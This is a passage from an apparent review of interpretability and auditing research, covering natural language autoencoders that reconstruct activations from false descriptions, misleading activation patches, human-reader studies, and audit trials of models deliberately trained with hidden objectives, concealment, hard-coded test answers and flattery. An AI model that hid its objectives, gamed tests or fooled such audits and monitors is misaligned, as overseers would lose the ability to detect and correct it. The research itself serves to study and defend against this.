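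A further test checked whether the verbaliser had learned to encode information in its choice of words or the order of its points. Rewording or reordering the descriptions would destroy such a code, but paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The text could still be false, because these changes preserve the meaning of false claims too.

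The most direct evidence of faithfulness comes from an intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the model's own activation:

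h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With α large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half of the time, however, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did work consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

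A vector built from text full of the word "mouse" might also have succeeded simply by making the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The resulting change to the activation produced more odd answers than a random change did, even though the edit had replaced only the idea of reward. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

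### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

These experiments don't show how much of an NLA's accuracy comes from reconstruction and how much from Claude's summaries. In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Anthropic used the company's released code to test this. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the instructions that Claude received for the warm start.

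In the main experiment, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. For a text advertising a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. They trained one NLA with these false statements and a control NLA with ordinary summaries, and kept the rest of the training the same. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims of both NLAs against 1,000 new texts. It could give partial credit, so the percentages below are average scores.

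| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | Claims true of the text after warm start | Claims true of the text after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with almost the same FVE, although the control's claims were true about eleven times as often as the other's. Training also made the control's claims less accurate while its FVE rose, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims in its own NLAs stayed roughly constant.

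False descriptions probably work so well for two reasons. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and the part of a description about the last word carries most of the information the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained on that part alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may have followed a pattern. If texts about a given subject tend to produce the same kind of falsehood, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. The description then identifies the activation much as the position of the highlighted words could reveal a classifier's decision in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations.

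Other runs in the same study were more encouraging. In one, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence vanished from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, and mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that carry no information about the activation leave less room for words that help the reconstructor. Training for reconstruction therefore seems to remove irrelevant content, but it keeps false content that varies with the activation.

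The study is limited to one small and fairly old model, and it used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The judge also compared claims with the input text, and a claim can be true of the text without being true of the activation. Most importantly, even the control NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's best, the Opus 4.6 NLA. The text supported 64% of that NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often Anthropic's NLAs are wrong. But the Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate than the control despite having a lower FVE (0.61), which is another sign that FVE is a poor guide to truth.

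### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. It argues that the reconstructor needs information that identifies the activation to rebuild, but not information about what that activation does in the model. The paper compares the description to a witness statement that lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

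In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the state from those words alone. An auditor would care about the remark on softening bad news, but it could be missing or false without making the reconstruction worse. If someone replaced it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

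Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not played the role they attributed to it, the answer would probably not have changed to California's capital.

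They interpret Anthropic's deletion results the same way. False claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing with it.

The rhyme and reward edits did change the model's behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this evidence came from steering the model, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading word that pointed to the same activation. This seems right. They also argue that the reward experiment does not show that the model had a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, would respond to the same steering. This matters less for an audit,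 because if the state carries information about the reward and affects the answer, an auditor has learned something useful whether or not it counts as a belief.

Šekrst and Geld's objection carries more weight for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this recognition directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLA descriptions mentioned it more often when expected. The mentions were more frequent on test transcripts than on ordinary use, rose or fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and tended to become rarer when the prompts were more realistic. The objection is that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. An auditor needs to tell the two states apart, because a model that detects odd formatting may not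 behave differently as a result.

Anthropic's researchers recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice fails where auditors need it most, because they have no known truth to check the descriptions against when a deployed model has a hidden objective. This slightly overstates the problem. Auditors can still use a hypothesis about a hidden objective to predict how the model will behave when someone changes its internal state, and Šekrst and Geld's own proposals rely on such tests.

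Šekrst and Geld propose that developers test a sample of the claims about what a state does by steering the model or removing the state. Reports should list these claims separately from claims that only identify the state. They should also give the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for those they cannot. A simple version of the test would start by editing a claim. If the reconstruction does not change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does change, the difference can be used to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment. Šekrst and Geld have not tried this, and since steering worked only about half the time for the rhyme, a failed test would not show that a claim was false.

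### Interventions that create their own effects

Interventions can also support a wrong explanation. When researchers patch in an activation from another input, they often replace only the component along one direction, which they think represents a particular concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even though the model does not normally use that direction.

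A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. For an input x, let

a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = 2b + c

Unit c carries the input to the output. Unit a also carries the input, but it does not affect the output. Unit b could affect the output, but it is always zero. Suppose a researcher believes the sum a + b represents the input. The sum is 1 on the input 1 and 5 on the input 5. To patch this direction from the second run into the first, the researcher adds 2 to each unit, which makes a = 3 and b = 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The sum therefore appears to control the output, but if the researcher copies over both units in full, so that a = 5 and b = 0, the output stays at 1.

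The patch used the variation in a to activate b, a normally inactive pathway. This also happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a misleading direction in one of the model's processing blocks reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block changed that preference by only 8%.

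Comparing the two patches is a useful control, but it is disputed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the control may reject good explanations along with bad ones. In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues say that patching a direction is not inherently unsuitable. They show a successful case on the same task, where earlier analysis had already located the relevant feature.

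Checking that the patch is no larger than natural variation doesn't solve the problem because, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two states it draws on. In the three-unit network, the patch has a length of about 2.8, while the natural difference between the two runs across units a and b is 4.

### Error bars and falsifiers fixed in advance

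Two proposals from 2026 try to make intervention tests harder to pass by luck or by choosing a favourable test. The first, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), deals with the statistics. Researchers usually run a few thousand interventions and report an average score with no error bar. They may also watch the results as they come in, look for more cases of a certain kind, and stop when they are satisfied. The proposal requires them to state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and to report an interval for the average score over both.

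If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this takes 738 tests. The formula does not allow anyone to peek at the results and stop early, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. A version that takes advantage of scores with little variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

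Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He tested whether simplified versions of the network, which kept at most half of the 512 units in one layer, behaved like the original. In both the original and each simplified version, he swapped some of the activations for one image with those for another, and checked whether their answers still matched. When he swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, the best simplification agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify that its true agreement was at least 90%. With a probability of 50%, the same simplification agreed only 69% of the time, and none of the twelve simplifications he tested could be certified at 90%. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless it states which interventions were used to test it.

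Error bars cannot correct for a misleading intervention. With enough tests, the false direction in the three-unit network would get a very narrow interval around a perfect score. Asiaee's method estimates a chosen score reliably, but he accepts that it cannot show that the score captures the causal structure of interest.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, addresses that gap by asking researchers to name, before they see the test results, the control that would defeat their claim. The claim counts only for the part of the effect that the control does not reproduce:

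specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

The control should go through the same procedure as the real intervention, but without the information that the claim is about.

Eftekharizadeh applied this standard to models that explain their own answers. He began each multiple-choice question by stating that a domain expert had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, three of the four he tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%. The cause of the answers was therefore known, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. He wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

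One test copied internal states from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining. This moved the model's predicted next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting states from another point or run, regardless of which option they represented, so the first result is weak evidence that the expert's choice carried over.

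Another test came closer to success but failed a control. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which option the expert had named, and in one model they accounted for about 95% of the variation in the relevant activations. Changing the activation along these directions affected the explanation more than changing it along random directions with similar statistical properties. Many studies would have ended there, but he also fitted new directions by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the expert's choice. These new directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, well above the limit of half that he had set in advance.

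A failed control of this kind does not show that the expert's input had no effect on the explanation. The information might have travelled by a route the test did not cover, so Eftekharizadeh records such results only as "not established". One model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Naming a different option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the effect may have come from that disagreement rather than from the option itself.

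## Experiments with human readers

Control experiments test an explanation against the model, but an audit's result also depends on how the reader uses the explanation. Researchers have measured how much people like or trust an explanation, how well they can then predict the model's behaviour, and whether they catch its faults. Results on these measures often diverge, so a favourable result on one is weak evidence about the others.

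### Experiments before 2025

In the position paper *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished explanations that describe a model from those that persuade a reader. If researchers' scores for explanations partly reflect readers' preferences, developers who optimise those scores may build the readers' biases into the explanations.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people perform best with the explanations they prefer. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

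The 65 people in the main group saw two kinds of explanation, ingredient lists and photographs, and 63% of them preferred the lists. They also trusted the AI slightly more when it gave lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake. Overall, people who received explanations did better than people who saw only the recommendations, getting 74% of the answers right compared with 68%.

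In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. The preference reversed, as 62% chose the photographs, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. This experiment alone would not have revealed the difference in how well people caught errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skip to save effort. An auditor's work may be closer to the prediction task, since auditors have to study the model anyway. Neither experiment shows whether people notice unfaithful explanations, because the AI was simulated and had no internal process that an explanation could misrepresent.

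Real models show a similar gap, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the plausibility of self-explanations and their precision.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations designed to win trust for a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then trained a classifier that did the opposite. It consisted of if-then rules that participants could read directly. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier itself or one of three simpler sets of rules that imitated it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

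| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court record appear | Agreement with the classifier's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four features | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of them | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the approved features | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

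Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students also knew from the instructions that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

An explanation can leave out race and still match nearly all of the classifier's predictions because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for an extreme case. Suppose that two features always have the same value, x₁ = x₂, and that

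classifier: yes if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: yes if x₁ ≥ 0

The explanation matches the classifier on every real case but gives the wrong cause, like the one that cited a film's director instead of the studio. Setting x₂ to −1 while leaving x₁ at 1 would reveal the error.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who, unlike the law students, did not know which features to worry about. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers relied on an artefact the researchers had planted in the training images, such as a text tag or a blurred background. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible artefacts but not the other.

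Some participants saw a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, and others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A third group saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined. A control group saw only the predictions. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment. The table gives the median ratings.

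| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no median rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, so Adebayo and colleagues are right to conclude that no method led people to reject a flawed model. But saliency maps and TCAV scores lowered the median for flawed models from 4 to 3, so the explanations seem to have made people less sure. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. This is probably because TCAV tests only concepts that someone has defined, and people learned from the warning which scores mattered.

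Readers could also mistake a sound model for a faulty one. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps numerically, they found that saliency methods often highlighted a tag in the image even when the model did not rely on it. An auditor who knows about the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

### Ratings of reasoning texts

Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users often treat this text as an explanation. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) examines whether the reasoning that helps models most is also what people find clearest. The test questions were about events that overlap in time, and each came with the facts needed to answer it.

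One study compared four kinds of text: the original reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, explanations of the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward, and the relevant facts that an algorithm extracted from the passage. The researchers trained four small language models on each kind of text. For each kind, 25 paid participants also read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

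Training on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but participants rated that reasoning lowest, at about 3.4 on average. They preferred the algorithm's texts, which scored between 4.56 and 4.86 on every question about clarity and faithfulness, although these texts were among the least useful for training. Participants also found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more mentally demanding to read, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the algorithm's texts.

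Participants' sense of having understood the model matters more for auditing than the comparison with training. They rated whether the reasoning had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, and the algorithm's texts scored 4.86, the highest of the four kinds. No model had produced those texts while reaching an answer; a program had selected the facts in them from the question.

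The study's ratings of "faithfulness" have the same limitation. They covered whether the text had gaps and whether it fitted the facts in the passage. A reader can judge both without knowing anything about the model, so the ratings measured plausibility as the term is used here. Nobody tested whether DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was faithful, so the experiment doesn't show that participants preferred the less faithful text.

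### Finding causes in a reasoning text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentence in a reasoning text affected a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved 15 easy maths problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If q is the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences, and M gives the next sentence the model writes, then sentence c affects sentence t when

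M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

differ in meaning. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random variation could not produce a difference. A language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only pairs that scored at most 2 or at least 8.

Eighty people answered 50 questions each. All had at least a bachelor's degree and English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Each question marked four sentences, exactly one of which affected a later sentence, and participants had to identify that one. As a hint, they saw how the later sentence would begin if the correct choice were missing. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant reached 48%.

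In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options repeats all the numbers in the problem, but deleting it makes no difference. The sentence that matters is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

Agreement among readers was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that readers were drawn to some of the wrong sentences.

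These results are less bad for reasoning texts than they sound. Deleting a single sentence can't reveal a cause that appears twice, and the 60 metres also appear in the problem. A participant who chose the sentence with the numbers misjudged the effect of deleting it, but may still have understood what information the model used. Deleting a filler sentence may also change only the order of the model's steps. In the example, the new text began "So first, maybe I should find", which could have led to the same calculation a little later. An auditor usually wants to know what determined the final answer, and Levy and colleagues did not test whether readers can identify that.

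The study shows that people cannot predict the results of this kind of intervention by reading the model's reasoning. An auditor who wants to claim that one step led to another should therefore delete the first step and check whether the second changes.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of 50 yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to the original question, and in the second phase they also saw its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations came second. Even so, an auditor who became that much more confident might stop checking, though their predictions had barely improved.

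The effect varied with the kind of alteration. Explanations helped most when the new question contained additional facts, raising accuracy from 76% to 82%. They made almost no difference when a language model had written the new question freely. When the new question reversed an assumption of the old one, accuracy was only 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Each figure is based on 100 predictions, so the differences between kinds of alteration are uncertain.

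The gain for human readers was much smaller than the gains for Hong and Roth's two language-model judges. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Language models therefore seem to be poor substitutes for human readers in this task. Mayne and colleagues also used language models as predictors, so the gains they reported may not hold for human readers.

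Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess on every question. Chen and colleagues' definition lets a reader conclude that the explanation does not settle the new question, and excludes such cases from precision. Having to guess on questions that an explanation did not address probably lowered the measured benefit of explanations. The requirement is realistic in one respect, however, because an auditor has to form expectations about inputs that no explanation covers.

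### Explanations that readers can change

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied a concept bottleneck model, whose design makes its explanations partly faithful. The model first estimates a set of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a patch of skin shows scale or plaque, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Readers can see the estimates and intervene on one by moving a slider, which immediately updates the model's answer and requires no technical skill.

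Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology used such a model as a second opinion on ten images of skin conditions, half of them melanomas. The model was right on seven of the ten images, and the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. All of them had both the model and explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations contributed. Half of the clinicians also had saliency maps and were right more often (81.7% against 75.0%), but with six people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

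Clinicians who didn't use the sliders agreed with the model on 81.8% of images. On images where they did use a slider, they agreed with the model's initial answer only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But clinicians may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't help if clinicians accept the model's wrong answers and reject its correct ones.

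An auditor can learn more from how the model responded to the sliders. Seven clinicians changed concepts 93 times, and only 14 of those changes altered the diagnosis, so the concepts they thought worth changing often had little effect on the model's answer. A clinician who only read the list of concepts might have assumed that the model weighed them as a dermatologist would.

Furby and colleagues also ran a larger study, in which 104 people, mostly students and university staff, played Blackjack with advice from a model. In this study, some groups saw the advice without explanations. Among players with the more accurate model, those who saw its concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was statistically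 significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but it was one of several comparisons and each group had only about 13 players, so it is modest evidence that explanations can improve decisions.

Sliders added less. Players who used them agreed with the model more often (86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1%) but were not significantly more accurate. They may have come to trust the model more than was warranted.

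The players' ratings barely differed between the groups. On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, players who saw the accurate model's concepts gave a score of 0.78 out of 1, while players who had used the same model without explanations gave 0.74.

### Cues that readers rely on

Lakkaraju and Bastani provide the clearest evidence about cues, because they kept the classifier the same and changed only which features the explanation mentioned. The students' written reasons confirmed that they looked mainly for race and gender. This was sensible, and the students who found those features correctly rejected the model. Students went wrong when the explanation omitted race and gender and they concluded that the classifier did not use them.

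The effect of agreement with the reader's own view is harder to isolate, as it was in the neurosurgeons' scores that Jin and colleagues reanalysed. Such agreement may have influenced the law students, since the most trusted explanation listed the reasons they had proposed themselves.

Readers seem to look for shared subject matter when judging which sentence in a reasoning text affected a later one. In another of Levy and colleagues' questions, the later sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and most participants correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16" as the sentence that affected it. The cue worked there because the model depended on the same sentence a person would have. It fails when a filler phrase influences the model, as in the question about James's sprints. Readers cannot tell from the text which case applies.

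Specific details in an explanation can help readers predict a model's answers or mislead them. Hong and Roth asked their volunteers to write down how they reached each prediction. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students, and a reader inferred that GPT-4 would apply the same condition to a related question. Readers improved most in cases like this, where the explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 used again. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader used the comparison to predict how GPT-4 would judge police officers. The detail sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer. Some readers abandoned a correct prediction because of details like this.

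Without an explanation, many of the volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. This assumption works well for close paraphrases but badly when the new question reverses a condition. Explanations often failed to correct it because they did not mention the condition that had changed. One volunteer noted that GPT-4 had said a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and could not tell what would follow if a condition changed.

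The evidence on fluency is weaker. Bhambri and colleagues' participants preferred texts that were easy to read, but those texts also differed from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in length, order and content. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people in the prediction task found ingredient lists more demanding than photographs as explanations, but people making their own decisions trusted the lists more. The researchers suggest that explanations requiring more thought may seem more competent. None of these experiments varied an explanation's fluency while keeping its content the same, so they can't show how much fluency matters by itself.

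### Expertise, attention and professional auditors

Neither general education nor a technical background improved the scores of Levy and colleagues' participants. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and others 30%. Familiarity with reasoning texts made no difference, though only 12 participants were unfamiliar with them. People who took longer over a question did not do better on it. None of these categories identifies people who study how language models work.

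Knowledge of the subject had mixed effects. The law students knew which features a bail model should not use, so they could reject the classifier when they saw those features. But the researchers could also use that knowledge to deceive them, with misleading explanations that contained what the students wanted to see. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a specific suspicion helped only when people also had a method that could test it.

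Asking people to predict a model's answers makes them pay attention, but explanations can still mislead them. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction experiment, people predicted the simulated AI's answer correctly only about 40% of the time when its explanation was incorrect. Hong and Roth's volunteers also made predictions, and their confidence still rose much faster than their accuracy. A prediction task does let researchers detect this overconfidence, and participants could learn from it too if someone showed them the model's actual answer after each prediction.

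Letting people question the model looks more promising, though the evidence is thin. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore different explanations of the bail classifier, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. An auditor would still have to think of the right question, which is easy when the fault involves race in a bail case and much harder when it involves a background blur.

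Small samples limit what these experiments can show about experts. In the dermatology study, the two groups of six clinicians had standard errors of 3.4 and 3.1 percentage points, so the difference between them would have had to reach about ten points to be statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test. An explanation that raised clinicians' accuracy by five points would be valuable, but this study would probably not have detected the improvement.

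The larger samples consist mostly of people unlike auditors. Buçinca and colleagues' online participants spent 7 to 10 minutes on the whole task, and Levy and colleagues' typically spent 44 seconds on a question. A professional auditor may work on one model for days, know its common failures and be able to run interventions. They could learn, for example, that filler phrases matter in that model's reasoning. But an auditor also has to find a fault without being told that one exists, and without a list of four possible answers. The experiments therefore give little idea of how often professional auditors would be misled, or even whether they would do better than these participants when they had only the explanation.

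## Audit trials with and without interpretability tools

Audit trials come closer to an auditor's real task. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. They then check whether the auditor's report identifies it. To find out whether an interpretability tool helps, they run the audit with and without the tool and calculate

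uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The researchers planted the behaviour, so they can check each report against a known answer. But uplift depends on the auditor as well as the tool. An auditor who ignores or misunderstands accurate output gets no uplift from it, and inaccurate output can still help if it happens to suggest the right question.

### Human teams and a hidden objective

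In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind trial in which four teams of people audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that sought high scores from its reward model, the automatic scorer that stands in for human raters during training. Its training data included invented documents about a study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

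Three of the four teams found the objective, but it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial among those in which tools that read internal states clearly helped. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. Results from four teams can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of data access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers also can't run the game again with the same people, because the players now know the answer.

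AI agents took the place of the human teams and investigated the same model in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text.

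### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many hidden behaviours instead of one. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded test answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They also trained all 56 models not to confess, using a more effective method on half of them.

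The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one further tool. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched. This standard is lenient, because a report with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A developer who acted on such a report might spend most of the time investigating problems that didn't exist.

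| Tool added to chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for text completion, user sampling and prefilling, success stayed at about 35%.

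The best tool worked much better on some models than on others. With text completion and a helper, agents succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The four groups are equal in size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour probably reproduces parts of them when it continues raw text. There may be no such documents to recover when a behaviour arises by accident.

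Five other tools read or altered the models' internal states. One gave the auditor the labels of SAE features that were active on 50 fixed prompts, after a filter had removed incoherent sets. Another used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation it receives as input. An oracle can guess a plausible answer from cues in the auditor's question, which an NLA can't do because it describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%.

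On average, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. The tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit in any group.

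SAEs helped in individual cases. One model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Agents with only chat identified this in 1 of 16 audits, while agents with an SAE identified it in 8 of 16. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led the agents with an SAE to ask about policy. However, agents with an activation oracle succeeded 14 times, and agents with either of two prompting tools succeeded 15 times.

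### Why correct evidence may not help

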